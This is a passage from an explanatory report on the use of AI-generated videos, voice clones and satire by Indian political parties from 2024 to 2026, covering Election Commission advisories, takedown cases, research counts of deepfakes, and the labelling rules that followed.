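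Parties could still use AI and did not have to label AI-generated content. The letter had no exception for satire. An obvious parody might fall outside the main ban because it does not appear authentic, but in the closing paragraph the Commission told parties to avoid any AI tool that "distorts information", which could describe almost any face swap. Modi reposted the AI video of himself dancing on the day of the letter, but it is unclear from the letter whether a leader could repost a similar video of an opponent.

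The advisory carried no penalty beyond the internal warning, so any further punishment depended on the police and courts applying the older laws. It also gave the Commission no direct authority over proxy pages, because its instructions were for parties, their representatives and their accounts. For the instructions to cover a page like Paltu Paltan, someone would first have had to prove that it belonged to the party.

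In an advisory on 1 March, the IT ministry had asked platforms to label synthetic media that could mislead and to obtain government permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. After the industry objected, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the request for labels. Neither version imposed duties on political parties. The Commission later asked parties to label AI content, a requirement it repeated in April 2026, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026).

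### The Karnataka animation, 4 to 8 May

The campaign's most contested takedown, of a cartoon video, was already under way when the Commission issued its advisory. On 4 May the BJP's Karnataka branch posted the 17-second video on X, captioned "Beware... Beware... Beware...!" in Kannada, the state's main language. In it, caricatures of Rahul Gandhi and Siddaramaiah, Karnataka's Congress chief minister, place a large egg marked "Muslim" in a nest beside three smaller ones marked for the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. A chick in a skullcap hatches from the large egg, and Gandhi feeds it "funds". It grows and pushes the other chicks out of the nest, and the politicians laugh.

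Reporters called the video an animation or a cartoon, and none gave evidence that AI was used to make it. Nobody could have mistaken it for footage, so the argument was about the BJP's claim that Congress would take benefits from disadvantaged Hindus and give them to Muslims. The Quint's *'Violative of Legal Framework'* (2024) notes that the Congress manifesto does not mention redistributing wealth.

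The post went up 24 hours before campaigning had to stop in the 14 Karnataka seats that voted on 7 May. On 5 May the state branch of Congress complained to the police and to Karnataka's chief electoral officer, who runs elections in the state under the Commission. The officer's staff could not approach X directly, according to one of them quoted in Scroll's *After poll campaigning ends, EC directs X to take down Karnataka BJP* (2024), so they referred the post to the state's cybercrime police, the Commission in Delhi and a local election officer, who had a criminal case opened.

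The cybercrime police sent X a removal notice the same day under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. A platform that ignores such a notice can lose its legal immunity for users' posts. X left the video up. On Monday the Commission issued its advisory to the parties, but reporters reported no new action against the post.

The Commission wrote to X on Tuesday 7 May, while people were voting, and ordered it to remove the post immediately. In the letter, quoted in Lokmat Times' *EC Orders X To Immediately Take Down BJP Karnataka's 'Communal' Post* (2024), the Commission called the post "violative of extant legal framework" and pointed out that X had not complied with Sunday's notice. According to The Wire, the letter came out thirty minutes before the polls closed. Lokmat Times had the text online by 6.04 pm.

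Commission officials said on Wednesday that X had removed the video (ThePrint's *'X' takes down Karnataka BJP's animated clip on Muslim quota row*). JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) says that the order went to the BJP and that the party deleted the post, but the Commission had addressed its letter to X. Before its removal, the post had been up for the last day of campaigning, the quiet period before the vote and nearly all of polling day. An earlier animation about Muslims on the BJP's national Instagram account had disappeared within about a day, after many users reported it. The Wire could not establish whether Instagram or the party had removed it.

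The Wire criticised the delay and pointed out that the Commission had announced no action against the BJP. When South First asked Manoj Kumar Meena, Karnataka's chief electoral officer, whether the BJP's state branch had received a notice, Meena mentioned only the order to X. Asked about action against the branch, Meena replied, "Cases already booked by us against state president and handle of X." According to an agency report carried by ThePrint, Meena's office had also asked the branch to delete the post and the branch had refused, which would make the lack of a public order to the party harder to explain.

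The criminal case named the BJP's national president, J. P. Nadda, its Karnataka president, B. Y. Vijayendra, and Malviya. Malviya wrote that Congress should thank the BJP for publicising its manifesto. LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Stays Proceedings Against BJP State President* reports that the court had already granted Nadda and Malviya interim relief when it halted the proceedings against Vijayendra until the other side responded.

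As far as is known, the Commission never directly answered the complaint about timing. Its closest response was a general defence of its record on 14 May, *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024). The Commission counted about 425 major complaints from parties and candidates, including roughly 170 from Congress and 95 from the BJP, and said it had acted on or closed 400. It listed the Karnataka takedown and the criminal case among its achievements but did not mention the three days. It also said it had begun sending notices to party presidents over their leading campaigners' speeches, to make the parties more accountable, but did not say it had sent the BJP one over the animation.

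The report also covered a complaint from Congress that an Instagram account called Bol Himachal had posted "morphed images" of its leaders. The Commission ordered a criminal case against the account and steps to remove the posts. So the Commission could act through the police and the platform against a page that was not openly a party's. It did not say whether AI had made the images or whether the page had ties to the BJP.

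The Commission is not known to have issued an order against any AI satire posted by an official account of either party. *Remove Fake Content Within 3 Hours*, a 6 May agency report published in Daily Excelsior, mentions the removal of fakes of Gandhi, Khan and Singh, but those were deceptive clips, and the report does not attribute their removal to the Commission. The Commission's list covered only "some prominent actions" and ended more than two weeks before voting did, so it may have issued an order that it did not publicise.

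## What researchers found, and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Fact-checkers and academics who counted AI content around the 2024 election found little of it. Their counts are a poor guide to how many AI videos the parties posted, because most of those videos were jokes and the researchers were mostly counting false claims.

### Counts of AI content

Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, sorted 258 election fact-checks that BOOM produced in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. AI featured in 12 of them, just under 5%. Nine of the 12 concerned voice clones and three concerned what Jacob called deepfakes, although strictly a cloned voice is also a deepfake. Old or unrelated pictures and videos were the subject of 111 fact-checks, and 53 concerned cropped, morphed or otherwise doctored material, such as the Amit Shah clip. Three of the AI fakes appeared days before Delhi voted.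 In two, cloned Hindi news anchors reported that an Aam Aadmi Party candidate was ahead in the opinion polls. The third was a made-up phone call between a politician from that party and a YouTuber.

Fact-checkers usually choose claims that are spreading and that people might believe. Satire, such as a video of Sonia Gandhi dancing at a bar, contains no claim to check, so it hardly figures in BOOM's total. Chowdhury gave New Lines Magazine the same figure of 12 in 258, but added that people had widely used rudimentary deepfake tools for satire, mostly without labels. The count also gives a clip with 3,000 views the same weight as one with 3 million.

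Even specialists looking for deepfakes saw fewer than they expected. Mayank Vatsa, whose department built the Itisaar detector, had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 but processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months. He told BOOM that good deepfakes in Hindi and other Indian languages took money and dedicated teams. That may explain why sophisticated fakes were scarce, but not why crude ones were, since Rizwan had cloned Modi's voice within seconds in 2023.

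Other counts gave similar results. Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organisation, debunked 224 items between 1 February and 4 June and found that cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage were the most common. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon searched 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 and found 62 separate cases involving AI. Their count includes only cases that journalists thought worth reporting.

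WhatsApp is harder to study because it encrypts its messages. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* used the contents of WhatsApp groups donated by about 400 volunteers from three villages in central and northern India. From more than a million items, Garimella examined by hand the 2,000 or so that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". Fewer than a dozen, roughly half of one per cent, were recognisably AI-made. They included pictures passed off as a new railway station in Ayodhya and a lip-synced video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims.

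The messages dated from August to October 2023, before the Madhya Pradesh voice clones and months before "Chor", so they cannot show what circulated during the campaign. The sample left out messages forwarded only a few times, and the volunteers were not representative of Indian voters. Garimella found no AI-written text, perhaps because it is hard to recognise, and a very good voice clone could also have gone unnoticed. In an interview during the election, published in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, Garimella put the AI share of the content his team had seen at "Maybe 1%", a spoken estimate rather than a published count.

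Garimella thinks the BJP had little need for AI. It already had a large, experienced network for spreading material on WhatsApp, and getting a message to people who will believe it is harder than making one.

### Four types of AI portrayal

Between 3 and 21 June 2024, just after voting ended, Daepp and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai who made AI content or tried to police it, including political consultants, influencers, journalists and fact-checkers. They then classified AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promoted or disparaged the politician. A label can make the use of AI obvious, but more often a cartoonish or exaggerated look is enough.

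| | AI obvious | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fake": the video of Modi dancing that he reposted | "Auth fake": a serious portrayal that its subject has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": Congress's "Chor" parody | "Deep fake": the clip in which Rahul Gandhi's cloned voice resigns from Congress |

The researchers' definition of "deep fake" is much narrower than the usual strict one, which covers examples of all four types. They wanted to reserve the term for the small group of portrayals that were both hostile and deceptive.

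Paltu Paltan's clip of Gandhi confessing that Adani and Ambani were helping Congress is difficult to classify. It was certainly derogatory, but its ambiguous caption led some viewers to see it as a deep roast and others as a deep fake. The BJP's montage with Mahendra Kapoor's recreated voice is also hard to classify. It promoted Modi and did not make its use of AI obvious, but Kapoor had been dead for 16 years and could not have authorised it.

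The interviews cannot show what ordinary viewers found obvious, because most participants were experts or elites and the researchers did not interview viewers. The researchers found participants through recommendations, and people who agree to discuss their work with researchers may be more scrupulous than those who run anonymous pages. Neither the interviews nor any of the counts measured an effect on votes, which would require comparing people who saw the videos with similar people who did not.

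### The debate over satire

Shukla and Schneier, quoted in New Lines Magazine, judged that most parties and candidates in the campaign used AI "constructively", with some mudslinging but "primarily to better connect with voters". The parties reportedly spent about $50 million on authorised AI content, and translated speeches and personalised messages probably helped candidates reach people. But the exchange between the BJP and Congress consisted largely of mudslinging, so readers can infer little about it from a verdict on the whole campaign.

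Campaigns may have wanted more malicious fakes than researchers found. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, told New Lines Magazine that he had refused 50 to 70 unsavoury requests. One client had a genuine but damaging video of a candidate and wanted it turned into a convincing deepfake so that the allegations would look false. Shukla and Schneier could fairly count such refusals as part of the restraint they observed.

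Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and that being open about using AI did not hinder them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that everyone would know it was AI. Shrivastav said people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". If that is right, a label does little to weaken a political attack, because viewers were never mistaken about how the video was made. The BJP's face swap of Gandhi could make the opposition look divided even to someone who knew the face was fake.

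The evidence for this comes from people who sell persuasion and have an interest in believing it works. Viewers may have laughed and thought no more about it. But a consultant who misjudged audiences for long would lose clients, so the creators' experience is some evidence.

Open satire can also mislead viewers about who is behind it. The page Inse Na Ho Payega had obviously put Sunita Kejriwal's face on an actress, but viewers could not see the page's links to a consultancy working for the BJP. Viewers who think a joke comes from ordinary citizens may take it as a sign of public opinion. Only disclosure of the sponsor, not an AI label, would correct that impression.

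The best defence of anonymous pages is that satirists sometimes need protection from the people they mock. The Kolkata police, for example, demanded the name and address of a user who had posted a video of Mamata Banerjee dancing. This argument is strong for individuals but weaker for pages that a party pays for, so a disclosure rule could apply only to those.

Anonymity also removes some of the pressure to behave well. Creators with reputations to protect told Daepp and colleagues that they feared prosecution and losing future work. Jadoun began visibly watermarking his output. Indian fact-checkers saw use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fall after it started charging a dollar a month, because paying tied users to identifiable accounts.

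### The labelling rules

The Election Commission's advisory of 6 May 2024 did not require labels. On 16 January 2025, during the campaign for Delhi's state assembly, the Commission asked parties, their leaders, candidates and leading campaigners to label anything that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Joy (2025) reports in *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* that Delhi Police had just opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party over AI videos of Modi and Amit Shah on the party's official X account. One of the videos put BJP leaders' faces on the villains in a Bollywood scene.

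The Commission issued more precise instructions on 24 October 2025, two weeks before Bihar began voting for its state assembly. *Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) reported that the label now had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. In a video it had to appear at the top of the screen. Parties had to keep records of their AI material, including who had made it and when, and show them to the Commission on request. They also had to remove misleading items from their official accounts within three hours of noticing them or receiving a report.

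The Commission also required parties to name the entity responsible for making each item, either in the caption or in the metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file). A party that used the metadata could comply without ordinary viewers seeing the name.

ThePrint reported that the Commission addressed the October advisory to party presidents, chairpersons and general secretaries, and issued it under Article 324 of the Constitution, which puts the Commission in charge of running elections. The advisory applies to all general elections and by-elections until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

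The Commission announced no exemption for satire in either advisory. In October it banned unlawful content that misrepresented a person without consent in a way likely to deceive voters, which leaves room for obvious parody. The labelling requirement has no such limit, so it would have required Congress to put a label across a tenth of the picture in "Chor". Proxy pages remain a gap, as they were in May 2024, because the three-hour deadline applies to official accounts.

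An amendment to the government's IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, covers proxy pages because it puts duties on the platforms that host them. According to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026), users and platforms must label AI-generated images and videos, and platforms must do so "prominently". The amendment also cut the time limits for taking down content of any kind from 24–36 hours to two or three hours. These duties apply all year, whoever runs the account.

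The amendment does not explicitly exempt satire either, but it defines synthetic content as material that looks authentic and could pass for a real person or event. A crude caricature therefore probably needs no label, while a realistic voice clone would need one even if its maker meant it as a joke. The platform does not have to tell viewers in either case that a party paid for the page.

### Later videos and the 2026 elections

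A case from Bihar had already shown that a label may not protect a video from a takedown order. On 10 September 2025 the state branch of Congress posted a deep roast on its official X account, a 36-second clip in which Modi dreams of his late mother, Heeraben, and she criticises his politics. Mishra (2025), in *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video*, notes that the clip carried the words "AI GENERATED", as the Commission had asked in January. By the morning of 17 September it had 7.1 million views, according to Scroll.

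Delhi Police opened a case on 13 September after a BJP worker complained, and four days later the Patna High Court ordered Congress to take the video down. The petitioners had called it defamatory and a breach of election law, according to Rediff's *HC orders Cong to take down AI video of Modi* (2025). SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* shows that the judges based their interim order on dignity and reputation rather than deception. The video's label was therefore no defence, though it might have answered a charge of deception. The judges held that "humiliating a sizeable class of persons" was unacceptable in a constitutional democracy, but it is not clear which class a video about one man and his mother had humiliated. Congress's Bihar branch deleted the post, Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi’s Mother* (2025) reported.

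A court soon ordered Congress to remove another video. On 17 December 2025 the party's X account posted an AI-made conversation between Modi and Adani. The next day, in a defamation suit brought by Adani Enterprises, a civil judge in Ahmedabad told the party and four of its leaders to remove it, according to The Hitavada's *Gujarat court orders Cong to remove deepfake video of Modi and Adani* (2025). Congress had also mocked Modi's relationship with Adani in "Chor", but no court is known to have ordered that video removed.

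In spring 2026, Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal held the first major elections since the IT Rules changed. In a press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Election Commission of India reported action on more than 11,000 social media posts since 15 March, including removals, criminal cases and rebuttals. The total covered all sorts of offending posts, including false stories about polling and threats to public order, and the Commission did not say how many involved AI or lacked a label. The figure is therefore evidence of enforcement but does not show how widely the labelling rules were followed. The Quint reported AI videos spreading unchecked during state elections in defiance of those rules, which suggests that breaches were not hard to find. Measuring compliance would require collecting the parties' AI posts and counting how many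 were labelled, and no such count is known.

The parties kept using AI after the elections. In September 2026, Indians were asking ChatGPT for pictures that looked like 1980s snapshots, and both parties used the trend to attack each other. The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) described the exchange in its Malayalam headline as Congress's van in Gujarat against the BJP's bar dancer in Italy. According to Manorama News (2026), Congress began it with a picture of Amit Shah. The BJP responded with pictures of Sonia Gandhi in a bar in revealing clothes, and Congress promised legal action.

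In 2024, proxy pages showed Sonia Gandhi dancing at a bar, whereas Manorama News attributed the new pictures to the BJP itself. The new pictures were stills made to look like photographs, so the IT Rules may well have required labels on them. The Commission's advisories deal with campaign material, and it is uncertain how far they cover jokes posted between elections. The critics objected that the pictures degraded a woman, which a label would not have changed.

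Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Inside an IT cell just for Gen Z* that AI visuals had become a prominent part of the BJP's social media output by October. In November the BJP's Puducherry branch and the Goa branch of the Aam Aadmi Party both used their official accounts to post an AI video attacking Rahul Gandhi. The Hindi newspaper Navabharat (2026) quotes Uday Bhanu Chib, head of the Congress youth wing, who called it character assassination and a sign of desperation. Chib was also one of the four leaders the Ahmedabad court had told to remove the video of Modi and Adani. Because the accounts were official, neither party could plausibly disown the post. The platforms' duty to label the video depended on how real it looked, and the Commission's labelling rule applied only if it counted as campaign material.

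Other cases from 2026 involved alleged deception. Police in Maharashtra opened a case against unknown persons over a video shared from the X account of Bhai Jagtap, a Congress leader. In it, a supposed police officer resigns rather than incriminate protesting students (Prokerala's *FIR registered over AI-generated video* (2026)). If the officer never existed, the clip was not strictly a deepfake, because it imitated no real person. In early November the BJP accused Congress of using an AI image of the crowd at an opposition rally in Delhi. Hindustan Times' *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (2026) names Jagdish Thakor, a former Congress MP, as the person who shared it. If the accusation was right, the image was a hidden and promotional use of AI, though it showed a crowd rather than a politician.

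On 23 November a BJP delegation complained to Delhi Police that someone had used AI to alter a speech by the party's president, Nitin Nabin, and asked for a forensic examination. The video appeared to show Nabin making controversial remarks about China, Pakistan and an Indian fighter aircraft. Police had opened a case by the next day, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). The BJP had wrongly called the Nirahua and Amit Shah clips deepfakes in 2024, so its claim about this video needed checking against the original speech.
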